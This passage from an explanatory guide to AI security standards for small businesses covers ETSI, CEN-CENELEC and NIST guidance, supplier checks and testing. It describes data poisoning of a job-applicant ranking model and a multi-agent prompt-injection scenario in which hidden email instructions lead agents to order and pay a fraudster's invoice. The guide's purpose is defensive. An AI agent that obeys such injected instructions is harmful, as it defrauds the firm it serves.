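The introduction contains four principles for applying the draft. Principle 3 is that AI security techniques are still evolving and do not suit every system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation.

The principle deals with the immature defences that ENISA's 2023 study described. Patrick Bezombes co-wrote that study, and StandICT.eu, a website that follows standards work, lists him as a convenor in its entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft.

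How much it helps depends on why the provider wants to avoid a technique. Suppose a consultant advises the company to train many separate models, each on its own slice of the data, and let them vote on every applicant. A false application would then affect only one model's vote. But to be certain of outvoting 300 false applications, the company would need more than 600 models, each trained on about 80 applications, which is far too few. The company could explain this in half a page and cite its cap on the influence of any one qualification as the alternative.

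The company's case would be weaker if the consultant advised paying specialists to monitor the system day and night. The technique exists and would suit the system, but the company can't afford it. Principle 3 bases its flexibility on the maturity and availability of techniques, and does not mention the provider's size or budget. The introduction accepts that the effectiveness of measures depends on "operational constraints" and the scale of the system. That might support an argument about cost, but it would be risky for a small provider to rely on it.

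In both cases, Principle 3 replaces engineering work with documentation. This helps when a day of writing replaces weeks of programming. But a firm has to understand a technique quite well to explain why it rejected it, and a company without a specialist may have to pay for that judgement. Adopting a simple measure, such as keeping old versions of the model, would be quicker than justifying its absence.

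The wording may also be weaker than it appears, because Principle 3 uses "can". In standards, "may" normally gives permission, while "can" describes a possibility. CEN-CENELEC follows this convention in the definition of an AI system, where it changes the AI Act's "may" to "can" and adds a note explaining the meaning. Principle 3 also appears in the introduction, where a standard does not normally set requirements or grant exemptions. Before relying on it, the company should check whether the clause on measures repeats it.

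### The promise of objective criteria

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. These criteria could be the most valuable part of the standard for a small provider, because Article 15(5) leaves each firm to work out what is appropriate.

The open text contains a promise of criteria but no pass mark, permitted error rate or minimum number of tests. The contents list shows three short parts where the criteria might appear: the required outcomes in clause 5, risk acceptance in clause 9, and "Acceptance criteria" at the end of the testing clause. In one national copy, "Acceptance criteria" shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for a separate threshold for each attack. The longer clause on measures could still contain some thresholds.

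The companion draft on risk management may support another reading, because it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If prEN 18282 takes the same approach, a criterion would be objective when the provider fixes it in advance and someone else can check it. The company's limit of five places would qualify, but so would a limit of twenty. An auditor could confirm that the company had kept to its limit, but could not use the standard to judge whether the limit was strict enough.

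Providers should arguably set their own thresholds, because a single European one would be wrong for many systems. A shift of five places in a ranking of job applicants may matter a great deal when an employer interviews the top three and hardly at all when it interviews the top fifty. But without a common threshold, a small provider needs some other way to find out what authorities will accept, such as published examples from comparable firms.

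The May draft contains the promise about objective criteria. A shorter summary of CEN-CENELEC's project on the website of DIN, the German standards body, leaves it out, but this does not show that the committee has dropped it.

### What has happened since the public enquiry

The public enquiry, which includes a vote by the national standards bodies, ended in mid-July 2026 (on 15 July in Germany, according to CEN-CENELEC's draft notice). In November, the project pages on the DIN and StandICT.eu websites still listed the May draft and gave no result for the vote, so a provider cannot tell from them whether the national bodies supported the text or what changes they wanted.

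On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make work on AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

ETUC reported that late in 2025 the AI committee adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. The closest precedent is EN 18286, the standard on quality management. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, according to Smith, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, nearly six months later. If prEN 18282 took as long, it would be adopted in early January 2027, close to its forecast publication date of 12 January. The forecast is plausible, although comments on attacks and defences may take longer to settle than comments on management procedures.

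Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a standard will normally go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, and will need a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. CEN is introducing these rules in two phases from the last quarter of 2026, which may be too late for this draft, but the AI committee already has special permission to skip the vote.

This gives the committee a reason to leave the text alone. Adding clear thresholds in response to comments, for instance, would be a technical change and could bring back the vote and the delay. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members have warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A late standard and a vague one are both expensive for a small provider, but the vague one is perhaps the lesser problem because the provider can at least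 start using it.

The Commission also has to review the published text before citing it. Its AI Office takes part in the working groups and continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the request, according to the Council of the European Union. This should make a late rejection less likely.

The company cannot safely wait for all this to finish, because the new dates for high-risk systems are fixed whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The description of the system, the list of weaknesses and the data poisoning measures would be useful under almost any final text.

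The company should label its records with the draft's heading titles as well as their numbers, because the numbers already differ between national copies of CEN-CENELEC's May draft. Section 10.3.2 covers preventing evasion attacks in the Slovenian copy, but detecting them in the German one.

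## Setting priorities with the NIST profile and control overlays

EN 304 223 gives no order of urgency, so the bicycle shop had to work out for itself that its database account came first. NIST's draft guidance rates its advice by urgency. It also covers criminals who use AI, who threaten even firms with no AI system to protect. The guidance is voluntary, so a European firm can use the ratings without taking on new duties.

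### The six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST built the draft on its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which is guidance for organisations of any size, with or without AI. The framework groups 106 outcomes, such as tested backups, into six functions and leaves each organisation to choose how to achieve them. The examples in the table come from the *Small Business Quick-Start Guide* (SP 1300), which NIST (2024) wrote for firms with modest security plans or none.

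| Function | Purpose | Example for a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Settle responsibilities and rules | Find out which security duties laws and contracts impose |
| Identify | Know what the firm has and what threatens it | Keep an inventory of hardware, software and services |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Require a second proof of identity at login |
| Detect | Notice attacks | Install antivirus software on every business device |
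| Respond | Contain an attack | Decide in advance who does what |
| Recover | Restore normal work | Check that backups are sound before using them |

Each outcome has a code. In PR.PS-02, "PR" stands for Protect, "PS" for platform security (the care of hardware and software), and "02" for the second outcome in that group. NIST uses the same codes in its small-business guides and its AI draft, so a firm can look up the same outcome in all of them.

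### Three focus areas and three ratings

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, applied the framework to AI. A profile keeps the framework's outcomes and sets priorities among them for a particular situation. This one, also known as NIST IR 8596, came out in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, a stage before the first full public draft. It has three focus areas:

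- "Secure" is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, including their data and suppliers.
- "Defend" is about using AI for security work, such as sorting real threats from false alarms.
- "Thwart" is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

The accountancy practice with a hosted chatbot needs Thwart and the parts of Secure that concern its staff and suppliers. The software company that trains its own model needs Thwart and all of Secure. Defend matters least to firms like these because much of it is written for security analysts, whom they don't employ. A firm that pays an outside provider to watch its network could use the Defend column as a list of questions for that provider.

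Every outcome gets a rating within each focus area. A "1" means high priority, to address first, and a "2" means moderate priority, to address next. A "3" means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low priority. They call the ratings subjective, based on observation and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust them. The ratings do not account for difficulty, so an easy task and a hard one can both get a "1".

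The Govern, Identify and Protect functions contain 74 of the 106 outcomes. The draft rates 19 of those 74 as high priority for Secure, 20 for Defend and 18 for Thwart. Only five are high priority in all three focus areas: recording weaknesses in the firm's systems, recording threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, training all staff, and keeping logs. A firm that is unsure which focus area fits could reasonably start with those five.

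### One row in plain words

The draft prints each outcome as a row in a large table. The row for PR.PS-02, on software upkeep, shows how the ratings work.

| Part of the row | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | | Maintain, replace and remove software according to the risk |
| General considerations | | Regularly check for and install patches to AI software |
| Secure | 3 | Ordinary security practice is enough |
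| Defend | 3 | Patch AI software so that attackers cannot exploit its flaws |
| Thwart | 1 | Attackers' AI could target neglected code, so scan for it and replace it |

Updating software is much the same task in all three focus areas, but its urgency differs. The profile rates the outcome "3" under Secure because an organisation updates its AI system as it would any other software. It rates the outcome a more urgent "1" under Thwart because attackers with AI can target old flaws in any program, including the accounting software of a bakery that has never used AI.

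Many cells contain only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", sometimes beside a high rating. For example, managing login details gets a "1" under Thwart because AI makes it easier for attackers to obtain them, although the defence has not changed. A small firm can read such a cell as advice to do a familiar task sooner.

The row sets no deadline for installing a patch. In the row on finding vulnerabilities, Megas and colleagues call for faster fixes than earlier policies required, but again set no deadline. The example deadlines in ETSI's guide are more useful to a web developer planning the week.

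### Attackers who use AI

AI has made tailored phishing easy, according to Megas and colleagues. Attackers can use it to gather personal details from social media, build a profile of the target, write messages that win the target's trust and generate convincing fake websites to link to. Poor spelling is no longer a reliable warning sign. Small firms may be more exposed because criminals no longer need a rich target to justify the effort.

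The safest defence against phishing works even if the user doesn't spot the fake. *Small Business Cybersecurity* (Eliot, Marron and Thorn, 2026), a NIST draft for firms with no employees, recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. One form is a passkey, which works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot use it.

The main change in fraud is the imitation of voices and faces. Megas and colleagues list manipulated audio and video among the ways attackers deceive staff, and some of the ID.me fraudsters had already tried them. In a small firm, the likely target is whoever pays the bills. The firm can protect against both cloned voices and forged emails, at no cost, by requiring staff to ring a number already on file before changing a supplier's bank details.

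AI also helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can operate network scanners, password crackers and other hacking tools. Megas and colleagues describe agents surveying a network, then breaking in, stealing passwords and collecting data. Attackers also use AI to write malware that antivirus programs fail to recognise. With these tools, attackers can hit more targets faster, and people who previously lacked the skill can carry out attacks.

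This makes slow updating riskier. Eliot and colleagues advise turning on automatic updates and checking for new ones at least monthly. The automatic updates now matter more than the monthly check, because a month gives an attacker plenty of time to exploit a published flaw.

There is better evidence for what attackers can do than for how often they do it to small firms. Megas and colleagues give no attack counts or losses in their account of these methods, and they expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected. A victim can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a phishing email, so any count would be uncertain. Models have improved since their December 2025 draft, so it may understate what attackers can now do.

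### The control overlays

The profile sets out results to aim for, and NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 lists controls for achieving them. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases for overlays. Its title follows a September 2026 executive order under which US agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The project still covers everyday systems such as chatbots. NIST has left earlier documents unchanged, so a firm looking for guidance may need to search under both names.

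| Use case | Planned volume | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI | NISTIR 8605B | The bicycle shop, with its customer assistant |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | NISTIR 8605A | The software company, with its ranking model |
| Using a single agent | NISTIR 8605D | The letting agency, if its assistant acts by itself |
| Using several agents together | NISTIR 8605D | A firm that links such assistants |
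| Security controls for AI developers | NISTIR 8605C | The software company, as the model's maker |

In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to predict outcomes or behaviour. Its two scenarios are a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires. The second system is close to the software company's, including the retraining that the dishonest CV-coaching business exploited.

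The outline covers 11 controls as worked examples and lists 48 more for possible inclusion. Each example states when in the system's life the control applies, what NIST assumes is already in place, how to adapt the control to AI, and which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. For instance, the entry on "least privilege" suggests a separate identity for each training program, with access only to the data it needs. The software company could give its retraining program an account that can read past applications but not alter them.

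Another entry says organisations should not release a model that does not meet their own quality measures. The company's limit of five places would be one such measure. As in the European draft, the company has to set the figure itself.

The main obstacle for a small firm is that NIST assumes in the outline that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has put in place NIST's "moderate" baseline, a long list of conventional controls designed mainly for government systems. Five of the 11 examples are already in that baseline, and for these the outline only adds advice on applying them to AI. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption. Until NIST changes it, a small firm can take individual ideas from the outline but could hardly follow the whole overlay.

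NIST planned to publish full drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026. On 20 October its project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### Standards for AI agents

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as able to make decisions and take action with limited human supervision, which is the main reason they need separate controls. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent may already have acted. If a hidden instruction reaches an agent, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it is allowed to read.

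Systems with several agents add risks from how the agents coordinate. Suppose the letting agency uses one agent to read tenants' emails, a second to order repairs and a third to pay invoices. A fraudster sends an email containing hidden instructions about an urgent repair. The first agent cannot spend money, but it passes the request to the second, which orders the work from the fraudster's company, and the third pays the invoice because the order looks genuine. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, so a check on any one of them might find nothing wrong. The agency therefore also has to control what the agents accept from each other.

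The draft profile already contains useful advice on agents, although it is scattered across many rows. A small firm could apply most of it to a single agent:

- Give the agent its own login, never a staff member's, so that the logs show who did what.
- Grant only the permissions its job requires, and review them from time to time.
- Stop it from running code, or confine the code to an isolated environment.
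- Make a named person responsible for its actions.
- Decide in advance when to switch off its freedom to act.

The draft also recommends that a person approve some actions, such as changes to a network. For a letting agency, the obvious equivalents are payments and changes to bank details.

NIST has put the agent overlays last in the series, so firms adopting agents now have no detailed NIST controls to follow. Participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop said that human involvement was still the standard for accountability, but left open how to assign responsibility for security outcomes. If the agency's manager has to approve every repair, the agent saves little time, and a manager who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them. The agency could require approval only above a set sum, but it has no standard for choosing that sum.

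### What reviewers asked for

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft profile through the workshop and the public consultation. Workshop participants supported the project and asked for more examples involving agents, a consistent vocabulary and a version that users could filter. They also wanted help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific because changes in technology would soon make them outdated.

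The last two requests conflict. "Maintain software according to the risk" will still be good advice in ten years, but a firm needs some expertise to judge the risk and decide what to do about it. An office manager without that expertise can follow "turn on automatic updates, and install critical patches within 48 hours", but 48 hours will be too long if attackers start exploiting new flaws within a day. General wording therefore suits a company with a security team much better than one without.

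The most practical answer is probably a stable profile with a short small-business guide that NIST revises more often. NIST already has such a guide for the main framework, but in November 2025 its list of small-business quick-start guides (NIST, 2024) had four entries, none on AI.

Such a guide would also need a narrow audience. Eliot and colleagues started with a 2009 publication for small businesses in general. After public comments, they narrowed it to firms with no employees because "small business" covered too many different kinds of firm. Whether requirements should vary with a firm's size is a separate debate.

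The profile is still some way from completion. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026, the last on usability. In August it published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). In November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft.

### Choosing a first ten outcomes

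A small firm should not simply start with every "1" in the profile. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, belongs to an outcome rated "3" under Secure and "2" under Thwart. Backups get a "2" and a "3". Megas and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication in a high-priority row on protecting networks, but a reader skimming the ratings could miss it. The draft assumes that organisations already have a security programme, and the ratings make sense for those that do.

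It is therefore better to choose the outcomes from the small-business guides and use the profile to adjust them. SP 1300 lists 41 actions, still too many for a first month. Eliot and colleagues single out five practices that greatly reduce risk: multi-factor authentication, strong and unique passphrases, recognising phishing, backups and updates. The first four rows below cover all five, because one outcome includes both multi-factor authentication and password managers. The other six rows add basic tasks from SP 1300. The selection and order are a judgement for a firm like the accountancy practice.

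| Order | Outcome | First step | Secure | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PR.AA-03, login checks | Turn on multi-factor authentication, starting with email and banking; use a password manager | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | PR.PS-02, software upkeep | Turn on automatic updates on every device | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | PR.DS-11, backups | Keep one copy disconnected and test that it restores | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | PR.AT-01, staff training | Show staff examples of phishing, and agree how to check payment requests | 1 | 1 |
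| 5 | PR.AA-05, access limits | Use standard accounts, not administrator accounts, for daily work | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | PR.AA-01, identities and passwords | Replace factory passwords, starting with the router | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | DE.CM-09, monitoring of devices | Install antivirus software on every computer | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | ID.AM-02, software inventory | List programs and online services, including AI features | 2 | 3 |
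| 9 | ID.IM-04, incident plan | Write down whom to call and who may make decisions | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | GV.OC-03, legal and contractual duties | List the security promises in client contracts | 3 | 3 |

The inventory may reveal AI that nobody chose to buy, since suppliers increasingly add it to existing products. If the practice finds that its email program can now summarise messages, it should look at the Secure column again, because incoming emails could now carry hidden instructions to the AI.

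A firm can move an outcome up the list when a contract or a recent incident makes it urgent, or replace one it has already achieved. The bicycle shop has two-step login and daily backups, so after testing a backup it could replace rows 1 and 3. The best substitutes are PR.PS-04, on keeping logs, and ID.RA-03, on recording threats. Both get a "1" in every focus area and are already on the shop's list of new work for the ETSI standard.

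## Checking the supplier of a hosted model

A firm that lists the AI in its software usually finds that other companies run most of it. Suppose the letting agency's assistant is part of its property management software, and the software vendor rents the model from a larger company. The three businesses then share the work of securing the assistant.

| | Model supplier | Software vendor | Letting agency |
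|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Selects, checks and documents it | Does the same for any data it uses for fine-tuning | Decides whether others may train on its data |
| Model updates | Makes and announces them | Tests its product on the new model and warns customers | Repeats its own tests and tells staff |
| Access rights | Protects the model and its own systems | Limits what the assistant can do and provides settings | Sets up staff accounts and closes them when people leave |
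| Connected data | Protects what it receives | Keeps customers' data apart and sends the model only what it needs | Chooses which mailboxes and folders to connect |
| Logs | Records requests to the model | Records what the assistant read and did, and lets customers see it | Reads the records and reports anything odd |
| Staff behaviour | Publishes rules of use | Explains the product's limits | Trains staff and decides what they may enter |

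The agency has a contract only with the vendor. If the model supplier loses data, it will normally tell the vendor, and the agency has to rely on the vendor to pass this on. The supplier also depends on other companies. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity authority, AI supply chains generally rest on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, each with its own set of companies.

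Nobody else can do the agency's share, because only the agency knows that an employee has left or that a shared folder contains copies of tenants' passports. If the agency connects that folder, the assistant will be able to read it, however careful the vendor is.

### What EN 304 223 asks of a buyer

Five provisions in ETSI's standard deal directly with bought-in models and services. The bicycle shop rents its model straight from the supplier, and it can do part of the work for each provision by itself.

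| Provision | Duty | What the shop can do alone | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Assess the AI risks of an external component | Work out what the model can reach and what a wrong answer could cost | The model's known weaknesses |
| 5.1.2-7 | Carry out due diligence on an outside provider | Read the published terms and keep notes | Evidence that the supplier follows the standard |
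| 5.2.3-2 | Justify the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | Write the justification, or choose a better-documented model | Nothing |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models | Send its own test messages again | Results of the supplier's security tests |
| 5.2.3-4 | Tell users before a model update | Post a notice beside the chat window | Warning of the update |

The shop can meet the first four requirements at a basic level without special help. It can't meet the last one if the supplier changes the model without warning. Under the standard, developers "shall" notify operators of security updates, but they only "should" help operators evaluate other model changes, for example with previews or fixed versions (5.4.1-3). The shop must therefore meet a requirement that depends on help its supplier isn't required to give. The best solution is a supplier that lets customers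 stay on a chosen version for a while, so that the shop can decide when to switch.

EN 304 223 recommends checking that providers follow the standard (provision 5.1.2-7). In its guide, ETSI advises chatbot builders to do this by asking their model and cloud providers for evidence. A large supplier may never reply to a shop with twelve staff. As a fallback, ETSI accepts that a small organisation developing an open model can review the provider's documentation and record the findings on a wiki page. The shop could reasonably do the same.

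The standard does not define "well-documented". In one of the guide's examples, a firm chooses a chatbot service that handles many languages well but has little documentation, and justifies the choice with performance benchmarks. The firm also has to assess the risks, add safeguards and share the paperwork with users in an accessible form. Choosing another model would be less work for most small firms.

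A supplier that follows the standard must tell its customers how it will use, access and store their users' data, and which security threats it could not resolve. The standard only recommends that the supplier share its test findings.

### The January 2026 guide for small businesses

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* is much shorter and covers some of the same ground. The centre wrote it with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and a council of Australian small-business organisations. They published it on 14 January 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026). It is for firms that use cloud-based AI and covers the risks of data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses at suppliers.

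The guide recommends checking the vendor's reputation, its use of other companies' tools, its terms on data and its process for reporting incidents. Contracts should cover data protection, notice of breaches and guaranteed uptime. The guide ends with a checklist of nine statements, such as "I know who owns the data", which an office manager could work through in an afternoon.

The guide is more practical than EN 304 223 on staff behaviour. It advises firms to define what staff may not upload, remove personal details and check the AI's answers. In one of its cases, from early 2025, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded people's names, contact details and health records to an AI system, which no check on the supplier would have prevented.

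It is weaker on technical matters a customer can control. The checklist does not cover what an assistant may do in connected systems, how much notice the supplier gives of model changes, or whether the firm should repeat its tests afterwards. The glossary describes prompt injection as malicious instructions in "user inputs", so a reader could overlook instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

One item on the checklist is to verify that the vendor "is committed to security". The PDF gives ISO 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as examples of frameworks to look for. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO 27001, while any vendor can claim to use NIST's voluntary framework. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has since dropped both names from the checklist on its website. This makes the item harder to use, because a small firm can't measure commitment the way it can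 look for a certificate.

The guide is enough for the accountancy practice as long as nothing is connected to its chatbot. The bicycle shop could start with the guide but would still need the written risk assessment that ETSI requires.

### Questions to ask

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), guidelines from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), broadly follows EN 304 223 and is meant to be usable by public bodies without AI security specialists. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Secure Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2026) contains ten questions for vendors. The list below combines the most useful points from both with the gaps in the January guide.

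1. Which plan is the firm buying, and whose model does the product use?
2. Will anyone train a model on the firm's data?
3. How long does the supplier keep prompts and files, and how can the firm delete them?
4. Which other companies handle the data, and in which countries?
5. What can the assistant read and do, and can the firm switch off each connection?
6. Which logs can the firm see?
7. How soon will the supplier report a security incident?
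8. How much notice does it give of model changes?
9. How has it tested the product against prompt injection?

The first question matters because plans sold under one brand name can have very different terms. The Cyber Readiness Institute calls ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot "public" tools and warns that anything entered into them is accessible to all. That warning may be useful for staff with personal accounts, but it is wrong for business plans whose terms keep customers' data confidential.

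The firm should look for the answers online before writing to anyone. It should send any remaining questions to the company it pays, which for the letting agency is the software vendor. A small vendor is more likely to reply than a large model supplier.

### What the evidence proves

Suppliers publish several kinds of evidence, including SOC 2 reports and system cards. A SOC 2 report is an American form of audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model.

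| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company manages information security systematically for the services in scope | That its model resists AI-specific attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing its AI work | That a particular model is secure |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An auditor tested whether stated controls worked over a set period | That they still work, or that they cover prompt injection |
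| System card | The developer ran certain tests on a particular model | That a product built on the model is safe, or that later versions behave the same way |
| Data-use terms | The supplier has made promises that a customer can try to enforce | That it keeps them |
| List of software components | The vendor knows which outside code it uses | That the code has no flaws |

None of this replaces the firm's own test messages.

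A certificate gives a firm little assurance until the firm has checked which products it covers, when it is valid and who issued it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its certificates for commercial products such as Claude for Work and deals with personal plans such as Claude Pro on another page, so a firm whose staff use personal accounts can't rely on the commercial list. Anthropic also names the issuer of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Schellman Compliance, and the board that accredited Schellman, so a customer can check both.

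### When to refuse a product or limit its access

In one of ETSI's examples, a chatbot's developers leave a model provider because the provider will not put their requirements in the contract. They choose another whose terms cover encryption, separation of customers' data, retention and limited logging, and ban training on customer data. A small firm can rarely negotiate such terms, but it can choose another supplier.

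A firm that handles client data should refuse a product if the supplier trains on that data with no way to opt out, won't say which companies receive it, can't delete it, or doesn't promise to report breaches. Staff can't fix these problems by using the product carefully.

Other weaknesses justify limiting how the firm uses the product. If the documentation is thin, the firm can start with low-risk tasks and invented data. If the firm cannot see what an assistant has read, it should keep the assistant away from client files. A product with no convincing tests against prompt injection can still be useful for drafting, as long as it cannot send messages, make payments or change records. The firm should write down each limit and the reason for it, since that note is also part of its risk assessment.

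### ChatGPT Business as an example

Suppose the accountancy practice is considering ChatGPT Business, a shared workspace with administrator controls and connections to company tools. Its maker, OpenAI, answers many of the nine questions publicly, but the answers are spread over several pages.

OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train its models on business customers' data by default. Its *Data governance and compliance* (2025) lists the same protection for ChatGPT Business and for ChatGPT Enterprise, which has more controls.

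OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, which concerns privacy. It ticks all three for ChatGPT Enterprise but only two for ChatGPT Business. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes "our products" as ISO 27001 certified, although the notice announcing the certificate names the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu but not ChatGPT Business. The practice should therefore read the scope on the certificate itself before relying on it.

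OpenAI says its latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and that customers have to log in to read it. The report examines security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. A good result would reassure a firm about OpenAI's own systems, but it would not show that the assistant ignores instructions hidden in a client's PDF.

The list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data, is more revealing. The July 2026 version (OpenAI, 2026) names 17 for ChatGPT Business, two of which are used only if the customer chooses certain features. When OpenAI's models flag content as breaking its rules, the company may share samples with outside moderators, some of them in the Philippines. For ChatGPT Business, these samples can include customers' content, while for Enterprise the list mentions only the moderation of custom chatbots. An accountant working on a fraud case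 might trigger a flag by accident.

OpenAI (2026) lists customer control over data retention for Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu, but not for ChatGPT Business. The Business plan also lacks a choice of storage region and custom roles for groups of staff, though it does include multi-factor authentication, single sign-on and three fixed user roles.

The practice would accept the contract by clicking a button. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) sets out these terms:

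- It reports breaches "without undue delay", with no deadline in hours. The promise covers personal data, so losing a client company's unpublished accounts might not trigger it.
- Customers may audit it at most once a year, at their own expense. A small practice will have to settle for summaries of other auditors' reports.
- Customers have 30 days to object to a new sub-processor. If the two sides cannot agree, either may end the contract, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the remaining period.
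- Customers are responsible for certain settings, including retention and deletion.

The company may announce new sub-processors in a blog post, so the practice should sign up for email notices. The practice would still have to ask whether the company gives notice when it changes the model and whether it tests the model against prompt injection, because the audits and the addendum don't settle either question.

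On this evidence, the practice could reasonably use ChatGPT Business for drafting and research. It could add client documents if its own confidentiality terms allow outside processing and possible review by moderators. It should leave the mailbox disconnected for now because of the risk of indirect prompt injection. If it needs that connection, it should first compare the controls in ChatGPT Enterprise and rival products.

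### Downloading an open-weight model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers need not send client data to a model supplier. It also decides when to change versions, so it can always warn users in advance, and it can keep whatever logs it wants. ETSI's examples include a law firm that combines an open model with its confidential casework for legal research.

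In exchange, the firm loses the supplier's safeguards around a hosted model, such as filters, abuse monitoring and usage limits, along with the staff behind them. OpenAI, for example, has a security team on call at all hours, which a small firm could not match. If the bicycle shop switched to an open-weight model, it would have to secure and update the server as well as the chatbot. It could also consider monitoring the model's internal states, a recommendation that did not apply to the hosted version.

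ETSI's guide suggests several checks on downloaded models. A small firm could do them in this order:

1. Download the model from its developer or another trusted source, and compare its cryptographic hash with the published one.
2. Read the model card, a summary of the model's abilities, limits and test results. If there is none, the duty to justify a poorly documented model applies.
3. Scan the file for malicious code that would run when a program loads it.
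4. Save the approved copy in one place and use only that copy.
5. Test the exact version that will run, including any compressed version.

A backdoor learned in training could still escape these checks, so low permissions are as important as they are for a hosted model.

NCSC-IE advises organisations that have installed an open-source model to keep checking whether its developers still maintain it, and to plan how to replace it quickly if they withdraw it or an attacker compromises it. In a small firm, this means giving one person the job of checking for announcements and choosing a second model in advance.

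If a firm rents a server for the model, the cloud company may hold the client data, so the firm has to check that company's contract and security too. NCSC-IE recommends comparing the options on cost, control, data location, security assurance and long-term maintenance. For a firm with nobody to maintain a server, a hosted model with good data terms will usually be safer. An open-weight model makes more sense when a client forbids outside processing and the firm has someone who can maintain the machine.

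## Testing the system and showing that it conforms

Security tests check whether a finished system resists attack. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a firm has met set requirements, such as those of a standard named in a contract. A customer may ask about both, because passing one does not guarantee passing the other. The bicycle shop could test its assistant thoroughly and still fall short of EN 304 223 because it never published a vulnerability disclosure policy. It could also complete all the paperwork and still run an assistant that gives out other customers' addresses.

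### The kinds of test

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18282, lists five kinds of test. The right-hand column gives examples for the software company that ranks job applicants.

| Kind of test | What it examines | The software company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Whether false training data change the model's behaviour | Add 300 false applications to a copy of the data, retrain, and measure how far holders of the made-up certificate rise |
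| Adversarial | Whether altered inputs produce wrong results | Change details that should not matter and see whether the ranking moves |
| Confidentiality | Whether outputs reveal training data or the model's design | Check whether an employer could tell from the scores who was in the training data |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Whether weaknesses already in the model help an outsider | Submit valid but unusual forms, such as one with most fields empty |
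| Composite and red-team | Whether somebody playing the attacker can reach a goal by combining methods | Ask a tester to get a weak applicant into the top ten by any means open to applicants |

The draft's chapter on testing also has a heading for "life cycle triggers", which presumably covers when to repeat the tests. The company retrains its model every three months, so each set of results applies to a model the company will soon replace.

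The company should also record what its tester assumed the attacker knew. An applicant sees only the form, while a former programmer knows which fields count most, so a model that resists the applicant may fail against the programmer. ETSI's report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* groups separately the techniques that require no knowledge of the model. It also covers ways to judge whether a set of tests is adequate, some of which use the values inside the model as it processes an input. A customer of a hosted model cannot see those values, so it must judge its tests by their number and variety and by the tester's persistence.

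EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025) requires developers to test whatever they release and operators to test a system before they deploy it. It only recommends independent testers, so the bicycle shop can rely on its own web developer, who will mostly look for mistakes he or she has already thought of. If the shop can't afford a specialist, its developer could swap systems for a day with a developer at another small firm. Each firm would then have a tester who is new to its system, though perhaps not one with much expertise in AI.

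### Published defences that failed

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can look at what failed and try something else. Researchers call such attackers "adaptive".

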